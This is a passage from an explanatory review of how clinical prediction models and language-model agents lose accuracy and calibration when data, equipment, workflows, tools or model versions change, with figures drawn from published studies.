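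A rough check using the table shows that emptier wards cannot fully explain the higher alert rate. Even if none of the 3,525 patients no longer on the wards would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to 14%, but the actual figure was 21%. At least 410 alerts a day came from patients who were more seriously ill than usual or whose records only resembled sepsis, and the counts don't show how many were in each group. P(X) clearly changed, and P(Y) and P(Y given X) probably did too, but neither paper reports the model's AUROC or calibration before and after, so we don't know which worsened first. The additional alerts certainly created extra work. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts may have set off the wrong response, because many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

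At Michigan, nurses reported the problem. Davis, Embí and Matheny would rely on such reports only as a last resort, because by then staff have already lost trust in the model and patients may have been at risk. A simple graph of alerts per patient would have shown the rise across the 24 hospitals by the second week. Someone would still have had to read patients' records to find out whether the alerts were false.

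Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned the new version. It outperformed the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differed greatly between sites, at 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another.

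The revised model also depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. The study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan. If an emergency department took longer to draw blood, more of its patients could develop sepsis before they had a usable score. An AUROC that excludes those patients would not reflect this problem.

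Changing a hospital's alert settings can also make a model perform worse, even if the model itself stays the same. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts, where the revised model ran without local tuning and staff did not see its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each hospitalisation, taken from the eight hours before sepsis or from the whole stay for patients who never developed it. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated a rule that many hospitals use to limit the number of alerts staff receive, which mutes a patient's alerts for eight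 hours after each one. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alerts muted later and more useful ones.

These evaluations show that the revised model is more accurate than the original, but neither covers a shock like the one in spring 2020, so they are not evidence that it is more robust.

### Equipment and image-taking routines change

Models that read medical images can depend on details that have nothing to do with disease. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but on only 1.2% from the NIH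 and 1.0% from Indiana.

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure overstates the network's ability, because ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs showed, would have scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. A separate network correctly identified which of the two places had produced an image more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient.

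Because the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled pneumonia, the researchers ran a more controlled experiment. They drew samples of 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between them, keeping the overall rate at 5%. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that when both had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The imbalance made the network look much better on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH but perform worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap in the unbalanced experiment is too large to be due to chance.

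This study compared hospitals rather than one hospital over time, but it also found equipment differences within Mount Sinai that could cause errors if the workflow changed. The inpatient wards used portable scanners from one manufacturer and the emergency department used another's, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. A network could identify the department from the image every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered the difference in equipment only later, when they looked through the images by hand. If a model had learned to treat the wards' scanners as a sign of pneumonia, moving those scanners to the emergency department would raise its pneumonia scores there for no medical reason.

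New equipment changes P(X), the distribution of the images. This is harmless if the model relies only on the lungs, but if it also relies on the scanner, P(Y given X) changes too. When a network trained at Mount Sinai was tested on NIH images, its AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.717, and the slope of its calibration plot was 0.047 instead of the ideal 1. Calibration seems to be more fragile than AUROC here. A hospital could look for this problem by comparing the model's average scores between scanners before and after changing equipment.

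Image models can also lose accuracy when the hospital stays the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on images collected up to February 2021 and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. The disease, the patients and the way staff took the images could all have changed.

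Sometimes an image model produces no prediction. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to detect diabetic eye disease. The system required photographs of a certain quality, which the clinics, with limited resources, could not always provide. Such a requirement protects the model from images it might misread, but leaves the nurse and the patient to deal with the missing prediction. Evaluators would miss this failure if they calculated AUROC and calibration only from the images that the system accepts.

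A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for eye disease that threatens sight. Of its 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral, for reasons that included disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight. A clinic would need a separate count of unreadable images to know how well the system fits its rooms and cameras. A sudden rise in that count would be an early sign of a faulty camera or a new photographer.

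### The model changes the care it predicts

Introducing a model itself changes the workflow. Treatment that follows an alert can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm, as in the earlier example of the woman recovering from surgery. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is.

In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, giving them a predicted risk of 30% and the other 900 a risk of 2%. Without alerts, 30 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others deteriorate, exactly as predicted. The next two columns show what happens if alerts lead to treatment that prevents some of the 30 deteriorations. In the last column, treatment prevents no deteriorations, but the alerts lead doctors to record the outcome in ten more flagged patients.

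| | No alerts | Treatment prevents 15 | Treatment prevents 28 | Ten extra diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 30 | 15 | 2 | 40 |
| Other patients with the outcome | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 2% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 45% | 10% | 69% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The model is the same in every column. It appears to perform no better than chance when its alerts prevent almost every deterioration they could, and appears to have improved when they prevent nothing and only generate diagnoses. In each case, P(Y given X) has changed only among the flagged patients, so calibration and ranking change together.

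The problem in the last column is a concern for sepsis models. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a standard definition that counts an infection as suspected only if a doctor orders a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient receives antibiotics. An alert can prompt both. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the revised model's measured accuracy. It could also have biased the comparison with the original model, because staff received only the revised model's alerts during the study, while the original ran in the background.

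They give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the original model, so the routine around them stayed the same. Neither reason is conclusive. The rate would also have stayed steady if prevented cases and extra diagnoses had cancelled out, and the earlier rate already included any effect of the original model's alerts. The result from Tufts is more reassuring. Scores there were hidden from staff and could not influence treatment, yet the AUROC per hospitalisation was 0.86, well within the range at the other four systems. The comparison is only approximate, because the Tufts study used a slightly different definition of sepsis and an untuned model.

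Davis and colleagues tracked a model at Vanderbilt that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no trend for two and a half years, then seemed to drift downwards in the final year. The hospital could have become better at keeping patients well after discharge, or the model could have begun to overestimate their risk. Outcome data alone cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, a hospital needs to record what staff did in response to each prediction, and it needs some comparable patients whose care the prediction did not influence. Davis and colleagues list how to handle such feedback between predictions and care among the field's open problems.

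## How much performance do hospital models lose over time?

Hospital models lose performance at varying rates. Researchers have tested models on data from one to ten years after training, and the change in AUROC has ranged from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.07. Calibration has been less stable, sometimes deteriorating while the AUROC barely changed. A sudden change, such as the new record system in Boston, can cause much larger losses, but slow losses are harder to notice.

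### Four unchanged systems in one organisation

Kopanitsa followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A predicts transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C helps outpatient specialists reach a diagnosis, mostly from laboratory results. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to predict an adverse outcome within 30 days. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study. The table shows how Systems A and D performed in validation, before deployment, and then in use.

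| | Validation | First six months of use | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| **System D** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.19 |

System B declined much like System A: its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and its slope from 0.99 to 0.69. System C's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82, but its slope fell from 1.02 to 0.85.

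In Systems A and B, calibration worsened before ranking did. System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error, while its calibration slope fell to 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.94). A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the loss of calibration. Kopanitsa also tested a shorter early period of three months, in which the average slope of the four systems fell by 0.08 and the average AUROC by 0.01.

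System D fits this pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, and the evidence for that fall is about as strong as for the fall in its calibration slope. By the end, it had lost more AUROC than any other system but had the best slope. Calibration can fail first, but a hospital can't rely on it for early warning with every model.

Some of the early loss may come from moving from tidier retrospective validation data to live use, rather than from decay. In that case, performance could drop on the first day and then stay level. The later losses are better evidence of change over time, because System A's slope fell from 0.88 to 0.71 while it was already in use.

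### What System A's figures mean for a patient

Kopanitsa does not say whether the slope and intercept were estimated together. If they were, the corrected logit is −0.36 + 0.71 × the logit of the predicted risk. A prediction of 60% has a logit of 0.41, which becomes −0.07, or a risk of about 48%. A prediction of 5% has a logit of −2.94, which becomes −2.45, or about 8%. With this correction, predictions above 22% turn out to be too high and those below it too low.

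The other convention estimates the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so it reflects only the total number of events. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on 2016 survey data, to later surveys. In 2024, an intercept of −0.36 under this convention corresponded to only 79% as many cases as the model predicted, although the model's AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850.

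The individual risks in the last column below depend on this convention and two further assumptions: that 9% of System A's predictions precede a transfer, as in the study, and that the logits follow a bell curve both among patients who are transferred and among those who are not.

| System A's prediction | Actual risk if fitted together | Rough actual risk if fitted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5% |
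| 20% | 21% | 15% |
| 60% | 48% | 38% |

Under both readings, System A overestimates high risks, but the two readings differ for patients with low predicted risk. If the numbers were fitted together, System A underestimates the risk for most patients on the ward, because most predictions are well below 22%. If they were fitted separately, it overestimates the total number of transfers, and its 5% predictions are about right. A team would need to find out how the numbers were fitted before correcting the system.

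A calibration slope can fall because the predictions become more spread out, which leaves the order of patients unchanged, or because the link between the predictions and the outcome weakens, which harms ranking. System A probably suffered from both. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a weaker link alone would have reduced its AUROC to about 0.74 by the time the slope reached 0.71, but the actual AUROC was 0.78.

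### Do missing and late data explain the decline?

Kopanitsa also looked at what else changed as calibration worsened. The figures below are standardised coefficients, so System A's −0.42 means that when missingness was one standard deviation higher, the calibration slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input missingness | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
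| Data latency | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome frequency | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The confidence interval for missingness excludes zero in all four systems, while the interval for demographics includes zero in all four. In Systems A and B, the fields most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and unfinished forms. Kopanitsa repeated the analysis with 12 regression models. Missingness and latency remained negatively associated with the slope in all 12, but demographics did so in only six.

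These associations are consistent with workflow-induced drift, but they don't establish it. Missingness and latency rose while calibration worsened, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will be correlated whether or not one affects the other. The changes could also share a cause. For instance, a shortage of nurses could delay the recording of vital signs and also change which patients go to intensive care, the outcome System A predicts.

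Kopanitsa's pooled regression includes a term for time, which removes only a linear trend. The study also found that changes in missingness and latency came before losses of performance. That would be stronger evidence if the changes had been abrupt, because when everything drifts gradually, last month's missingness tracks the trend almost as well as this month's. A better test would check whether unusually large jumps in missingness were followed by unusually large drops in calibration. A hospital could also compare wards that adopted the same new form at different times.

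The contrast with demographics is weaker evidence than it appears. The mix of ages and sexes at a large organisation seldom changes much in two years, so it was unlikely to explain much. Patients can also become sicker without becoming older. Kopanitsa warns against concluding that changes in patients were irrelevant.

Staff responses could also explain part of the decline. Ward teams reviewed a list of the patients System A rated high-risk, and any transfers they prevented would lower the slope. Systems A and B, which prompt staff to act within hours, lost the most calibration, but they also rely most on fresh data, so the pattern fits both explanations. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it.

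The study's small size also limits how far its results generalise. Each system contributes only 18 to 24 months of data, and all four belong to one organisation. Because the systems are anonymous, nobody else can check whether the same products decline elsewhere. Kopanitsa excluded frequently retrained systems, so the results describe models that are rarely or never retrained.

### Models that kept their ranking

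Other researchers have found much more stability. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on older records, then tested it on records up to 2021 without retraining. Many of them work for Dedalus HealthCare, the software company behind the models.

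None of the six models showed a significant change in AUROC between test years, even during the pandemic, but the alerts were less stable. The table gives the results for the community hospital.

| | Patients with the condition, 2018 → 2021 | Patients with an alert, 2018 → 2021 | AUROC, 2018 → 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% | 0.905 → 0.907 |
| Delirium | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 0.976 → 0.962 |
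| Sepsis | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% | 0.963 → 0.956 |

The share of patients with a sepsis alert rose by 45%, although sepsis did not become more common. The rise began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably came from the growing number of observations in each patient's record. Records also grew longer at the heart centre, but alert rates there hardly changed. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. It stayed stable for kidney injury, which the researchers identified from laboratory values instead of discharge diagnosis codes. Coding habits can change, so some of the apparent drift may come from changes in the labels.

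The researchers concluded that the models had remained clinically useful, because their net benefit did not change significantly. Net benefit rewards true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold. For sepsis at the community hospital, t was 2.67%, so one true alert outweighed 36 false ones. The extra alerts, about five for every 100 patients, would therefore reduce net benefit by only as much as losing 0.15 true alerts. That weighting may be right for sepsis, which can kill quickly, but it makes net benefit a poor guide to whether nurses will tolerate the extra work.

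The German results contradict Kopanitsa's less directly than it might seem, because two of the most likely causes of System A's decline, latency and feedback from alerts, could hardly have affected the German test. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues replayed old records and scored each patient at the end of the stay, after late results had arrived, and staff had not acted on the predictions.

Some evidence from live use favours the models. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) evaluated models for the same three conditions in hospitals' everyday work and found an average AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 on retrospective data. These figures are also for predictions at discharge, which are easier than predictions on the first day.

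A model for forecasting hospital bed needs in Western Australia continued to rank patients well after deployment conditions changed, but its risk estimates became less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained the model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.875, slightly better than the original 0.860. But the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients, rose from 0.012 to 0.047.

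The hospital would add up the individual probabilities to estimate how many beds it needs, so errors in the same direction accumulate. Over the six years the forecast was wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. With about 208 visits a day, that is an average of less than four percentage points per patient. The quarterly figures ranged from 0.5 beds to 13.1, with the highest in early 2022, during the state's first major wave of COVID-19. The equivalent error in the original data was 0.04 beds, but the researchers had fitted the model to those data, so the best later quarter, at 0.5, is a more realistic baseline.

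Models can also keep ranking patients accurately for much longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, in which researchers trained ten versions of a model, each on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, and the one trained on 2017 data had 0.878. The best, at 0.881, used data from 2013. Using data that was nine years older therefore lowered AUROC by less than 0.03, while System A lost more than that in under two years. AUROC measures only ranking, so the older versions could still have misjudged patients' risks.

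### Moving to a second hospital

Performance at a new hospital and performance over several years are separate tests of a model, though both involve a change in the deployment environment. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which Mount Sinai Hospital's delirium model went into live use at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. Morningside's patients were older, and different proportions had dementia or were there for surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.91 at Morningside, compared with 0.94 at the original hospital. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* reports acceptable ranking of patients by risk over 13 months of live use at the original hospital.

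This is one of the better results for a model used in practice. However, both hospitals belong to the same health system, so their records and routines may be more alike than those of unrelated hospitals. About three in four flagged patients at Morningside did not have delirium, though the share was even larger at the original hospital. The monthly rate of detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6% after the model went live. If many of the extra diagnoses were in flagged patients, they could have inflated the AUROC.

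In another live test, a change in the patient mix could be mistaken for model decay. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUROC for a model that predicts death after surgery. The original data included outpatients, while the live test covered inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, and a model can easily rank them below seriously ill inpatients, so leaving them out could lower the AUROC even if the model itself had not become worse.

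A high AUROC at a second hospital does not show that the predicted risks are right. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a model for predicting radioactive iodine-resistant thyroid cancer had an AUROC of almost 0.90 on patients from outside its original setting. But its calibration slope was only 0.304, and 61% as many cases occurred as it predicted. A doctor could have used the model to decide which patients to see first, but its risk estimates were too inaccurate to share with them.

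### Does every model decay?

In a much larger experiment, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) combined four common types of model with 32 datasets and found that performance worsened over time in 91% of the 128 pairs. For each pair, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments, each of which trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a randomly chosen delay. They divided the mean squared error at that point by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means that the typical error had grown by about 41%.

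The 91% is not an estimate for clinical models. Only four of the datasets came from hospitals, and they concerned delays to outpatient examinations, not patients' health. The others covered flight delays at 15 airports, 11 share prices, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Some of the models were also badly suited to the task. Models built from decision trees normally can't predict a value higher than any they saw in training, so their predictions for a share price that keeps rising will eventually be too low. The 91% is also only the share of pairs that got worse, and doesn't measure how much worse they got.

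Vela and colleagues compared models on weather data chosen to have no abrupt changes. A neural network performed well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler linear model stayed accurate throughout. The same slow change in the environment can badly degrade one model and leave another almost unaffected, so measuring how far the data have shifted is not enough to tell how much performance a model has lost. In other cases, the median error stayed low while the spread of errors widened, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at average performance.

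### Why fewer deaths do not show that a model is stable

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a hospital system in New Jersey, reported that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals. The index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts a rapid response team when the score is high enough. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients and found an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjusting for differences in risk.

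This is evidence that the programme as a whole helped patients. RWJBarnabas Health attributes the improvement to staff training, greater awareness and faster notifications as well as the score. Rapid response teams became involved in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. The announcement contains no AUROC or calibration figures for different periods, so the model could have become less accurate during the study while better responses still saved lives. For AI that reads tissue samples, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *High Time for Pathology AI* that testing a model's accuracy and testing its effect on patients require different studies.

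The way the study chose its patients also makes it hard to read the result as a sign of stability. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), "high-risk" meant a score above 60 on the index itself. If scores drifted upwards, healthier patients would enter the group and its death rate would fall. Suppose 1,000 patients score above 60 and 231 of them die. If drift then adds 308 healthier patients, of whom 12 die, the death rate falls to 18.6%, as it did in the study, even though no lives have been saved.

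Nothing suggests that drift on this scale took place, and the risk adjustment is meant to account for such differences. The unadjusted death rates imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death, compared with 18% after adjustment, which suggests that patients in the later group were somewhat less ill to begin with. To find out whether the index itself had changed, RWJBarnabas Health would need to compare the index's predictions with outcomes in successive periods for all patients, not only those with high scores.

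## What happens to language models and agents when their working conditions change?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes free text as input. A ward model like eCARTv5 reads the same 97 inputs for every patient, so a hospital can count how many are missing, but nobody can list in advance what people will type into a language model. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* points out that people who use health tools are often tired or ill, and that roughly 14% of health searches contain typing errors.

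Many applications built on a language model send each request to an outside provider, which can change or withdraw the model. By contrast, a hospital that runs a conventional model on its own computers decides when to replace it. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking database, so it is also vulnerable to changes that other people make to web pages, file formats and software.

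### Medical questions in a different form

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and left the patient descriptions unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. The table shows three of the six models they tested.

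| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the fewest points of the six models. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 3 to 19 points.

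Bedi and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, but the altered questions may also be harder. Instead of only picking the best option, a model has to decide that the best remaining option isn't good enough. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many points doctors would have lost.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) changed the format more and used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in July 2026. They removed the answer options and had a separate model judge whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Average accuracy across 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two MedGemma models, which Google trained specially for medicine, lost the most accuracy.

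Exam questions circulate widely online, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, but they were still accurate on the rest. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of their high scores, though a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a question was new to the model.

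Changing how a medical case is presented can also affect a model's performance. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) describes a test that added contradictions to 40 cases. GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score on the study's main index by 39% but improved Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%.

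### Repeated runs of one task

A language model can also give different answers when nothing has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this inconsistency separately from sensitivity to change. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which call for skills such as web browsing and working with files. They also used the 26 tasks, out of 50, that have no known errors in τ-bench, a simulation of an airline's customer service.

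Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, but small differences in how the provider's computers round numbers can still change an answer. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent's score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Its overall score is the average across tasks. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, an earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so the figures in the first preprint are too low.

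Suppose two agents are both 80% accurate. One always completes the same 80% of tasks and scores 1. The other completes each task in four runs out of five and scores 0.36. The first is easier to manage because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. The second would complete a given task five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

A tester can easily mistake an agent's inconsistency for sensitivity to change. If a tester ran the second agent once on an original task and once on a reworded version, the agent would pass the original and fail the reworded version 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even if the rewording had no effect.

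### Agents whose tools and instructions change

Rabanser and colleagues then made tools and logins fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and data formats in the tools' interfaces, and reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. The robustness score for each change is the agent's accuracy under that change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The table gives τ-bench results from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

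| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in normal conditions | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed interfaces | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, looks as robust as GPT-5.5 because it had little accuracy to lose. An airline that required at least, say, 70% accuracy would reject Claude 3 Haiku under any conditions. Because the score is capped at 1, it also cannot show whether an agent gained from a disturbance. With only 26 tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between the scores mean little.

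On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents handled faults well, scoring at least 0.95 on Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task leaves the agent few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads an open-ended question may start the wrong web search and build on its results.

Other tests found much larger losses from faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveys several of them, including AgentChaos, in which faults in the connection to the language model cut the success rate by up to 50 points. In another, which included missing tools and silently corrupted data, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22% of trials. Retrying is a good response to a brief outage, but it doesn't help if the tool is permanently unavailable. The high scores under faults on GAIA and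 τ-bench are therefore evidence only about the faults the researchers chose, and they acknowledge that they did not test database migrations or new versions of a tool's interface.

Changes to the list of available tools can also cause errors. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, found that extra, irrelevant tools did more damage to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, than edits to the tools' descriptions or formats. Without changing the model's parameters, they added a layer of software that checks each tool call and gives the model a chance to correct it. On a test of 200 tasks, accuracy rose from 58% to 80.5%, which is 45 more correct answers. The layer fixed 33 of the 45 failures that the changes had caused, so at least 12 of the extra correct answers were on tasks that the model would have failed even without the changes.

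A tool can also run without errors and return bad information. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 steps and disturbed them partway through. They ran eight models on the clean and disturbed versions three times each. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

| Disturbance | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
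|---|---|---|---|
| Changed terms, units or symbols, or missing conditions | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| False premises, altered data or conflicting sources | 22 | 25 | 15 |
| Misleading or inconsistent reasoning | 51 | 53 | 43 |
| Pressure towards a particular or overconfident conclusion | 32 | 28 | 29 |

Faulty evidence reduced the agents' accuracy by 22 points but reduced the share of steps that moved the task forward by only about one point. The agents showed weak resilience, recovering by the end from only 17% of the errors that spread beyond the step where they first appeared. A user who watched only whether the agent kept working would not notice the problem.

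The scoring makes some of these losses hard to interpret. The researchers counted the original answer as correct even when they altered the data, so an agent that calculated without error from the altered figures would fail. This is reasonable if the task contains enough clues to reveal the alteration, but otherwise the task is impossible.

### A new model under the same application

When a provider retires a model, applications that use it can be forced to change. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Human raters who read a sample of these late moves classed only 40% as repairs to a live application and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, so Kim overstates the result by describing these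 applications as already failing. However, Kim could not count applications that nobody fixed.

Longer notice seems to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of moves came late, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. But leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

About 8% of the genuine moves in the sample involved a silent failure. In one application, error-handling code turned an error message into a normal-looking result, so the application identified every animal's breed as "Golden Retriever". This resembles the hospital feed that carries an old value forward after its connection fails.

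A replacement model that is better on average can still get questions wrong that the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. In one of their examples, the old version of the model Qwen answered a question about the loudest animal on Earth with "blue whale", and the new version answered "howler monkey". The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong.

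*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such flips in models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but it got 5.7% of the older version's correct judgements wrong. At that rate, if an old model handles 800 of 1,000 cases correctly and the new one 840, about 46 cases go from right to wrong and 86 from wrong to right.

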